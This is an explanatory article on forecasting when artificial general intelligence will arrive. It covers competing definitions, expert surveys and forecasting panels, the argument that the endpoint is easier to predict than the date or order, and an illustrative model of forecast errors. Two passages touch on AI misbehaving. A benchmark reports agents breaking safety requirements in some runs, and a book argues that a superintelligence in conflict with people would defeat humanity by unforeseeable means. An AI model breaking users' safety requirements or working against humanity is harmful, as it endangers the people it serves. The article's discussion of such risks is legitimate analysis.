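# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why the order of capabilities is harder to predict than the endpoint

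## What an AGI forecast predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Definitions vary, but AI researchers, companies, professional forecasters and policy analysts publish estimates of when AGI will arrive. Over the past five years, those estimates have moved from around mid-century towards the near term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

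People who forecast AGI may be predicting that it will arrive, when it will arrive, or the order in which its component abilities will arrive. The parents of a newborn make all three kinds of prediction. They are almost certain that the child will learn to walk and talk, and they expect both to start at around twelve months, give or take a few months. These average ages are too close together to help much in predicting whether the first step or the first word will come first. But parents can count on the child sitting up before walking, even without knowing the month of either, because nearly every child does.

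The *endpoint* is the eventual arrival of AGI or superintelligence, the *date* is when that happens, and the *order* is the sequence in which separate capabilities reach a stated level. A *milestone* is a specified task whose first completion by an AI can be dated. A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who in 2015 expected AI to write software before it could wire a house, but put both in the 2060s, would have been right about the order but decades too late on software.

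### How current systems learn, and what they can do

Most leading AI systems are large language models, programs that acquire their abilities from data instead of hand-written rules. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts it to make the right answer more likely next time. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts after that stage, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. A model that gave the correct continuation a 25% chance every time would have a loss of about 1.39.

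In *reinforcement learning*, usually a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that earned a reward, such as writing code that passes its tests. The method is older than language models and also works on robots. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure rewarded a simulated robot for movements that helped it get around, then transferred the trained model to a real robot, which walked without further changes to the model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

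In December 2026 AI is strongest at work done inside a computer. Progress over the past year has been greatest in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, as Lee notes, while lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI without seeing their professions transformed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, operates ordinary software directly. OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return from a wage statement, and it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). OpenAI also rated it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. AI is less reliable at personal errands. *日常生活成AI最大考驗* (張, 2026) reports results from ShellBench, a November benchmark in which AI agents work through somebody's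 cluttered emails, receipts and calendars. Astra had the top score, completing 62.5% of tasks, and across all models 15.7% of runs broke at least one safety requirement. Robots are further behind. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that they struggle with simple things such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables, and *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try, only demonstration videos.

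### Definitions in use

Two much-quoted definitions come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. *Full automation of labor* exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both definitions, respondents were asked to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers have adopted.

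The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The panellists forecast whether more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, rather than whether it will exist.

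The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, centres its forecasts on a narrower milestone, the *Automated Coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A system could reach this milestone and still be poor at other work, such as law. For AGI, the group uses "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

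Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines AGI even more strictly. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must have every cognitive ability humans have, including those of the most exceptional people. It should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body. He reserves the term superintelligence for systems that can do things no human brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes a test Hassabis has since suggested, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

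OpenAI's charter sets a much lower standard for AGI, defining it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected the objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not think Astra was AGI either, but her more basic objection was that no definition is stable enough to judge the model against, and that which work counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

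Benchmarks did not settle whether AGI had arrived. Brockman called ARC-AGI-3 "saturated", meaning that models have more or less reached its ceiling. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as a test of exploring an unfamiliar environment, working out how it behaves, identifying a goal and planning how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. (A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.) ARC Prize called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming AGI. Someone who had forecast AGI for 2026 and someone who had forecast it for 2040 could therefore both see the same model as consistent with their forecasts.

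### How far the definition moves the date

The AI Impacts survey is the most extreme example. Its combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with the wording of the questions. An occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one large task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so one odd sample cannot explain the result.

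Grace and colleagues do not know why the full-automation estimates were later than the HLMI estimates, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the full-automation question, respondents had to estimate when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have led them to give later dates. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have estimated when automation would be adopted, although they were told to consider only whether it was possible. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

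The effect of the four jobs would be the most awkward explanation for anyone who relies on these numbers, because it would mean that the same researcher could hold two very different expectations about nearly the same event and give one or the other depending on whether the question brought to mind a specific job, such as surgeon. The survey results don't show which answer deserves more trust.

Definitions don't account for all the disagreement. LEAP's AGI is in most respects an easier target than HLMI, because it involves no physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost five times as much as a person, although the comparison with a 90th-percentile professional is harder. Yet in spring 2026 LEAP's experts gave a median year of 2050 for it, assuming it comes this century at all, which is slightly later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The comparison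 is loose, because different people answered differently structured questions, but it fits Sarma and colleagues' conclusion that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different dates even when they agree on definitions.

They also distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. A model might be able to do all of a firm's accounts years before the firm stops employing accountants.

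When a forecaster changes the date for AGI, the definition of AGI may have changed too. Hassabis said "five to ten years" in January 2026 and two to three years in October. In January he included physical intelligence in AGI, while Kanchwala's account of the October forecast refers to the full range of human cognitive abilities and doesn't mention the body. Hassabis says he is updating towards earlier dates, and he probably is, but the two ranges alone don't show how much of the change comes from that. Forecasts of other events can also be misquoted as forecasts of AGI. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 from two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, but those dates are for the Automated Coder, not AGI.

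### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A single forecast year, such as 2047, is usually one point from a probability distribution. The full forecast gives the chance that the predicted event will have happened by each year. The forecaster puts that chance at 10% by the 10% year, 50% by the 50% year (the median), and 90% by the 90% year.

A forecast can spread its probability over decades, which the median alone doesn't show. In the AI Impacts survey, the 10% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2027 and the median was 2047. For full automation of labor, the 10% year was 2037 and the median was 2116. The 2047 median therefore leaves out that the same researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about four years of the survey. The median also depends on how the question is asked. Respondents who had to name a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, while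 those who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

Most of these distributions have a long tail of late dates, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than today but can be late without limit. One AI Futures Project forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. (The group's model gave him 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.) The remaining 20% covers every later year and the possibility that it never arrives. With a tail this long, the average arrival year, if it can be computed at all, is well after the median. The AI Futures Project noted in a reply to a reader that if progress looks slower than expected, its forecasters may become less certain of the date, because the probability moves into the tail and spreads over more years.

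Then there is the condition attached to the number. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through gives the overall chances:

| By the year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This arithmetic puts the year in which AGI becomes more likely than not between 2050 and 2065, later than the 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's own heading. The estimate is rough because median answers to two questions do not combine exactly.

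Other conditions matter more for policy. The HLMI question was conditional on no major disruption to science. The AI Futures Project admitted in 2026 that it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed the dates excluded that possibility. It now states that all its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so its 60% by January 2030 applies only if nobody pauses development.

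## The argument that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path

A forecaster can be almost sure that AGI will arrive and have little idea when. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is an "easy call" that artificial minds will exceed human ones, but a "hard call" to say in which year.

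### Easy calls and hard calls

The book's introduction, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, gives two everyday examples of easy calls. Anyone can predict that a lottery player will lose, even though nobody knows how the player will choose numbers or which numbers will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. In both cases, almost all the ways the details could turn out lead to the same outcome, so not knowing them hardly matters.

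Dates are harder to predict than endpoints. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, it would have been very valuable to add that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, but Szilard had no way of knowing that.

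The case for putting the arrival of superhuman AI on the easy side and its date on the hard side comes down to four claims:

- Machines that think better than people are physically possible. Brains show that matter can think, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had already produced the best possible thinker.
- If the laws of physics seem to allow something, someone will eventually do it. Quirk found this rule among the book's own examples of easy calls.
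- Success doesn't depend on any one method. In MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, the institute notes that tens of thousands of researchers and engineers, with tens of billions of dollars, are working on the problem. If larger language models stop improving, it expects them to try other algorithms, not to give up.
- The date and the intermediate steps depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

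The argument depends mostly on the rule that someone will eventually do whatever is possible, which is weak as a general rule. Physics seems to allow a city on the Moon and a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, but nobody has built either. The rule is more plausible for AI because incomplete versions already sell, so developers don't have to fund all of the development before earning revenue.

Yudkowsky made the point about unknown discoveries long before the book. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that different kinds of problem call for different ways of forecasting. Engineers who understand every part of a moon rocket can calculate its path before launch. For a project that resembles many earlier ones, the record of those projects is a better guide than careful thought about the new one, because planners are too optimistic. Yudkowsky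 thought that neither method works when the underlying causes change, and that the best anyone can do then is think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the considerations strongly favor one side. He was willing to predict that technological progress would speed up once minds running a million times faster than human ones did the engineering, but not by how much. Even a perfect reasoner might be unable to say how long an AI would need to solve various problems, he wrote, because the answer might depend on "features of an unexplored solution space".

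In that debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about the endpoint but not the path. According to Hanson's summary from the same day, both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to come first, while Yudkowsky expected people to write the program by hand, but neither method produced today's leading systems.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky estimated that no one can predict the timing of a major development more than about one or two years ahead. He argued that a forecaster can't know AGI is decades away without knowing which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard each is to find, and people rarely know that until they have finished the puzzle. The same reasoning applies to order, because someone who can't list the missing pieces can't say which will be found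 first.

Yudkowsky and Soares seldom draw that conclusion about order themselves, but Michael Dickens does in his newsletter post *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026). He argues against people who expect AI to keep improving at programming and research but never to learn strategic planning or physical work. He points out that AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and was settling century-old conjectures every week by August 2026, and he extrapolates that it will soon learn things it is now bad at. He declines to predict which ones, or in what order, and wouldn't be surprised if robots outdid the best human electricians by 2029. But he thinks it is easy to predict that AGI will arrive "before long", unless developers "hit a natural wall or intentionally stop building AI".

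"Before long" is a vague claim about the date, and Dickens bases it on the order in which AI has gained its skills. He argues that AGI is near because helping to develop better AI is already one of AI's best skills. His argument depends partly on order, because it wouldn't work if AI had learned to wire houses first and to do research last. But he doesn't have to forecast that part of the order, since it has already happened.

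His exception for an intentional stop makes the prediction conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares's easy call is that superintelligence will come if people keep trying to build it. They want an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI, which would be pointless if they thought superintelligence would arrive whatever people did. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) notes that they chose the "if" in the title deliberately.

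### Where the analogies hold

Ice melting in hot water is a poor analogy for AGI, whose arrival date is unknown, because we can easily predict roughly how long the ice will take to melt. The motions of its many molecules average out, and people have watched a great deal of ice melt, but there is no similar record of civilisations developing AI.

A radioactive atom is a closer match. If its half-life is one minute, nobody can predict the second at which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. That near-certainty depends on the chance of decay staying the same every minute. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a steady arrival rate of 5% a year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is then about 8% after fifty years and under 1% after a hundred. Now suppose the rate starts at 5% but halves every ten years, because researchers run out of ideas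 or investors lose patience. Then the chance that AGI never arrives is about 49%.

The prediction that AGI will come eventually assumes that people will keep working on it until they succeed. MIRI acknowledges that AI research slowed in the late 1980s and 1990s, and that more slowdowns may follow. The money and people now in the field are good evidence that research would continue if one method disappointed, but weaker evidence that it would continue after thirty years of disappointment, or after governments decided to end it.

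In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky tells of an Australian who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, since "either I win or I don't". The man had treated one combination of numbers and millions of others as two equal possibilities. Yudkowsky calls the correction an *antiprediction*, a forecast that sounds bold but only excludes one tiny set of possibilities. "AI will improve until it is exactly as capable as a person and then stop" describes such a set, so it is reasonable to expect AI that reaches the human level to go past it. But "AI will stop somewhere short of human ability" covers a wide range of possibilities, so the argument gives very little reason to expect AI to reach that level.

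Yudkowsky wrote in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that he couldn't predict any of Garry Kasparov's moves against a lesser grandmaster, but could predict that Kasparov would win. He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but knows where the car will end up, provided that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads. A reader pointed out that a thermostat works similarly. If it is set to 20°C, the temperature is predictable, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. In each case, the outcome is predictable because something detects deviations and corrects them.

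Another reader gave the example of a pinball, which falls into the hole at the bottom however it bounces. Its path is hard to predict because, if each bounce multiplies an error fivefold, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres in twelve bounces. But a pinball can't correct its course. It ends up at the bottom because every part of the table slopes that way, and a ledge in the wrong place would stop it, whereas Kasparov would look for a way round an obstacle.

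AI development is more like the drive than the pinball, because companies want to build AGI and change direction when a method fails. That is a reason to expect the endpoint to be more predictable than the path. However, Yudkowsky's friend has presumably been to the airport before, or at least seen it on a map, while the companies don't know which methods will lead to AGI.

According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess in the book itself to support a different conclusion, that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by some means that people can't foresee. They compare it with Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human, although nobody can say with which moves. They assume that the superintelligence exists and is in conflict with people, so the comparison has no bearing on whether or when one will arrive. Their argument also depends on the choice of game. AI Impacts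 contrasts chess with tic-tac-toe, at which nearly everyone learns to force a draw, so extra intelligence doesn't help and the stronger player's win isn't predictable.

Szilard's bomb is the only one of these examples that is a new technology, and it supports the argument less clearly than it seems to. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If one of the best physicists alive could get the endpoint wrong, it was easy to predict only for someone who already had the right idea. Szilard's prediction is also famous because it was right, so a fair test would include scientists who predicted technologies that never arrived.

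The atomic bomb shows why an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. In a 2021 discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger argued that physics determined both how easily people could see that a bomb was feasible and what building one would take, namely rare materials, many scientists and a huge industrial project. Someone in 1800 who was told that new physics would one day allow bombs that destroy cities could not have known whether a government or a lone inventor would build the first.

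Rohin Shah replied that technologies usually improve gradually, and that forecasters should assume this will continue until they learn of a specific reason to expect otherwise. For the bomb, that reason was the new physics. He guessed that AGI involves nothing comparable. Paul Christiano likewise expected future progress in a field to resemble its past progress. If they are right, the path to AGI will largely continue trends that people can already measure, and it should be easier to foresee than the path to the bomb was. The easy-calls argument would still hold, but the contrast between endpoint and path would be weaker.

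Quirk accepts that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones, but objects that the comparison with physics implies the confidence of a natural law. The objection seems fair, because the median expert on the LEAP panel gives an 80% chance of recognisable AGI before 2100, which is much less certain than ice melting in hot water. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that easy calls can fail. Their example is Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash in which her death would have been an easy call.

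### A model of shared and separate errors

Whether the order of capabilities is harder to predict than the date depends on what kind of errors forecasters make. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that capability *i* arrives at

*T*ᵢ = *C* + *m*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ is the date at which the forecaster expects the capability. *C* is a shift common to all capabilities, such as a recession that delays everything by three years. *e*ᵢ is an error that affects only that capability, as when robot hands turn out to be harder to build than anyone thought. Both kinds of error average zero, follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. The common shift has standard deviation τ and each separate error has standard deviation σ. (The standard deviation is a measure of the typical size of an error.)

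Take two capabilities, with *i* expected before *j*. They arrive in the wrong order if *T*ᵢ is later than *T*ⱼ. Subtracting one from the other gives

*T*ᵢ − *T*ⱼ = (*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ) + (*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ)

*C* has cancelled out, because a delay that affects everything equally leaves the order alone. The difference between two independent errors has standard deviation σ√2, so the chance of the wrong order is

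Φ(−(*m*ⱼ − *m*ᵢ)/(σ√2))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The average arrival date of *n* capabilities has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of τ² + σ²/*n*. The separate errors contribute σ²/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows because capabilities that come early partly offset those that come late. The common shift contributes τ² however many capabilities there are.

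If ten capabilities are expected one year apart, with separate errors of three years, two neighbours swap places 41% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Two capabilities expected five years apart swap 12% of the time. Without a common shift, the average date is off by about 0.95 years, so a forecaster could predict the date well but not the order. Adding a common error of five years makes the date very uncertain without making the order any harder to predict. If the separate errors then shrink to six months, the forecaster can predict the order well, but the date remains very uncertain.

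| Common error (τ) | Separate error (σ) | Typical error in the average date | Neighbours swap | Pairs five years apart swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3 years | 0.95 years | 41% | 12% |
| 5 years | 3 years | 5.1 years | 41% | 12% |
| 5 years | 0.5 years | 5.0 years | 8% | Almost never |

The order is therefore harder to predict than the date only when the separate errors are larger than the common one. Even then, the difficulty depends on how much of the order someone needs to know and on the gaps between expected dates, because capabilities expected twenty years apart will rarely swap. With separate errors of three years, the chance that all ten capabilities arrive in exactly the expected sequence is under 1%, but on average only about ten of the 45 possible pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Such a forecast may be accurate enough for a company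 deciding which of two skills to train its staff in, but not for a government whose plan works only if nine steps happen in sequence.

The prediction that AGI will arrive eventually can be right even if the predicted date and order of capabilities are wrong. If all ten capabilities in the model were delayed by thirty years and reordered, they would still all arrive, but only because the model is built so that each one has an arrival date. The model shows that someone can be confident about the endpoint without knowing the date or order. It provides no evidence that this confidence is justified.

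### Objections to the thesis

Forecasts normally get less accurate the further ahead they reach. In a 2024 argument on the online forum LessWrong, one critic called it a cop-out to claim the reverse for AI without a good reason. Someone answered that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 although nobody can predict the weather two months ahead. The critic replied that this compares an average with a single case, and that the climate of 2040 is still easier to predict than the climate of 2100. Another participant added that people who understand a late stage can usually say something about earlier ones. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even without knowing its colour.

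The critic is right that being far away doesn't make an event easier to predict. An endpoint is easier to predict than the path only if something makes many different paths lead to it, and anyone who makes the claim should say what that is. For the arrival of AGI, a decent answer is that well-funded people want it and switch methods when one fails. The critic didn't dispute that someone will develop superintelligence one day. The dispute was about what happens next, and the same answer doesn't help there because nobody is trying to bring about the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

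The easy-calls argument can also meet the astronomer's standard, at least loosely. Dickens predicts that AI will soon learn to do things it is now bad at. If a large group of abilities stopped improving for a decade despite heavy spending, that would count against both his prediction and the easy call.

Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions* essay defends claims supported by several separate arguments, any one of which would be enough. If three routes each have a 50% chance of leading to AGI, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%, but only if the routes are independent. If all three need the same chips or the same investors, one failure can block all three. A reader also complained that Yudkowsky kept showing that a sudden leap in AI's abilities was possible and then treating it as inevitable.

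The endpoint is harder to predict if AGI requires every capability on a list. If each of ten capabilities has an independent 2% chance of never arriving, the chance of getting all ten is only 82%. The date also depends on the slowest capability instead of the average. In the model with separate errors of three years, and capabilities expected one to ten years from now, the slowest arrives after 12 years on average. That is two years later than the last one was expected, because any of several capabilities expected near the end may be delayed. Separate errors now move the date by about 2.1 years instead of 0.95, which makes the date harder to predict separately from the order.

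How much this matters depends on the definition. A single task that machines can't do could delay HLMI indefinitely, but not LEAP's version of AGI, which allows some failures. In the model, requiring only nine of the ten capabilities shortens the average time to arrival from 12 years to 9.9. A system that could plan better than governments would be dangerous even if it couldn't fold laundry, so concerns about superintelligence don't depend on a system having every capability on the list.

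Critics are right that nobody can strictly refute a prediction of AGI that gives no date. Each year without AGI is still evidence against the prediction, but that evidence builds up slowly. Someone might be 90% sure that AGI will come and think that, if it is coming, it has a steady 5% chance of arriving each year. After twenty years without AGI, that person should still be about 77% sure that it will come.

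Yudkowsky has tried to hold himself to account. In the *Disjunctions* essay he describes asking himself how worried he would feel about having to write an excuse if a prediction failed, though this measures his confidence rather than his accuracy. In the comments he accepted $10 from a reader who will collect $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligence without any attention to safety and the world doesn't end. The bet has no deadline, and the reader can't collect until someone builds one.

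A rough window makes the claim easier to test. MIRI has said that it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived within two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. That is a wide forecast of the date, but it could prove wrong. Forecasters also need to fix the definition in advance, or the twenty years could end in a dispute like the one that followed the release of GPT-6 Astra.

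## Dates from surveys, forecasting panels and markets

The simplest way to get a date for AGI is to ask people when they expect it. AI Impacts asks AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel, the website Metaculus takes answers from anyone with an account, and journalists ask the people who run AI companies. The latest answers range from "it has already happened" to the twenty-second century.

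### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has since run a longer series of surveys under Katja Grace, with nearly identical questions each time.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation of labor (every occupation) |
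|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon", but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

The HLMI date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Forecasts had not been getting steadily earlier before that, since 2047 is within the range that Müller and Bostrom reported a decade earlier, though they asked different people a different question. The respondents also changed between Grace's surveys. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts only 45 people who answered in both 2016 and 2022. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two.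 That change could have produced the earlier date by itself, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them, of which 18,459 worked. After a pilot in which it offered payment to one group but not another, it offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply or decline.

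The response rate was 15%, so the sample could still be unrepresentative. The clearest bias AI Impacts could measure made the dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than everyone else, but they were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In the *fixed-probabilities* framing, AI Impacts asked for the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the *fixed-years* framing, it asked how likely HLMI would be in 10, 20 and 40 years. It randomly assigned each respondent to one framing for the whole survey.

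To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's three points, where *F*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that HLMI will exist by year *t*. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with a long tail of late dates. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, fix each curve, and the team picked the pair that made the squared gaps between the curve and the person's answers as small as possible. Then they averaged the curves of all *n* people:

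*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The published median is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and shows why averaging the years directly would not work. The median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the average was 1,310 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. For full automation, the average was about 784,000 years.

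A smaller problem with the fitted curves is that a gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave it 99.98%. When he used curves that match every answer exactly, the overall result hardly changed.

The framing of the question matters far more. People asked to name the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving typically chose one 20 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year typically gave 30% at 20 years and 50% only at 40 years. The occupation questions show the same effect. For retail salespeople, the median answer among people given the year 2043 was a 50% chance, but about 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

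Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The fitted curves for the two groups reach 50% around 2040 and 2057, and combining them gives the published date of 2047. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may make four decades seem like a normal wait, but nobody has shown this. The researchers also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years from the direct HLMI question and 93 years for full automation.

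### The case for a range

Adamczewski recommends summarizing the survey by saying that AI researchers consider it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. He thinks nobody should reduce the survey to a single median year.

The survey data behind the claim that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 can also give a 20% chance by 2048. Most of the difference comes from two choices Adamczewski makes. He merges the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, which give much later dates, partly because he found that people had reported the task result far more widely. He also takes the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. If three researchers give 1%, 10% and 90% for some year, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%, so a few confident people can raise the mean a lot in the early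 years. In later years, people who are confident that it won't happen keep the mean down. With the original method, the task question gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110.

He is very confident that analysts should show how widely experts differ and moderately confident that they should merge the two questions, but he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. These levels of confidence seem about right, though his advice to give a range is easier to accept than the range he chose. Merging makes sense if the two questions describe nearly the same event and neither answer deserves more trust. But anyone who suspects that thinking about surgeons and truck drivers distorted the occupation answers should leave them out, which makes the range start earlier than 2048.

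He also reports how much researchers disagreed, which the averaged curve doesn't show. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Many were nearly certain that full automation would happen by 2080 or 2100, and many were nearly certain it wouldn't, so an average of around 50% would match hardly anyone's view.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids one weakness of the AI Impacts series. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, including employees of AI companies. The panel also has about 60 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer a new set of questions each month and can explain their reasoning.

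Because the panel is stable, the Forecasting Research Institute can see whether individuals change their minds. In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, the institute reported in June.

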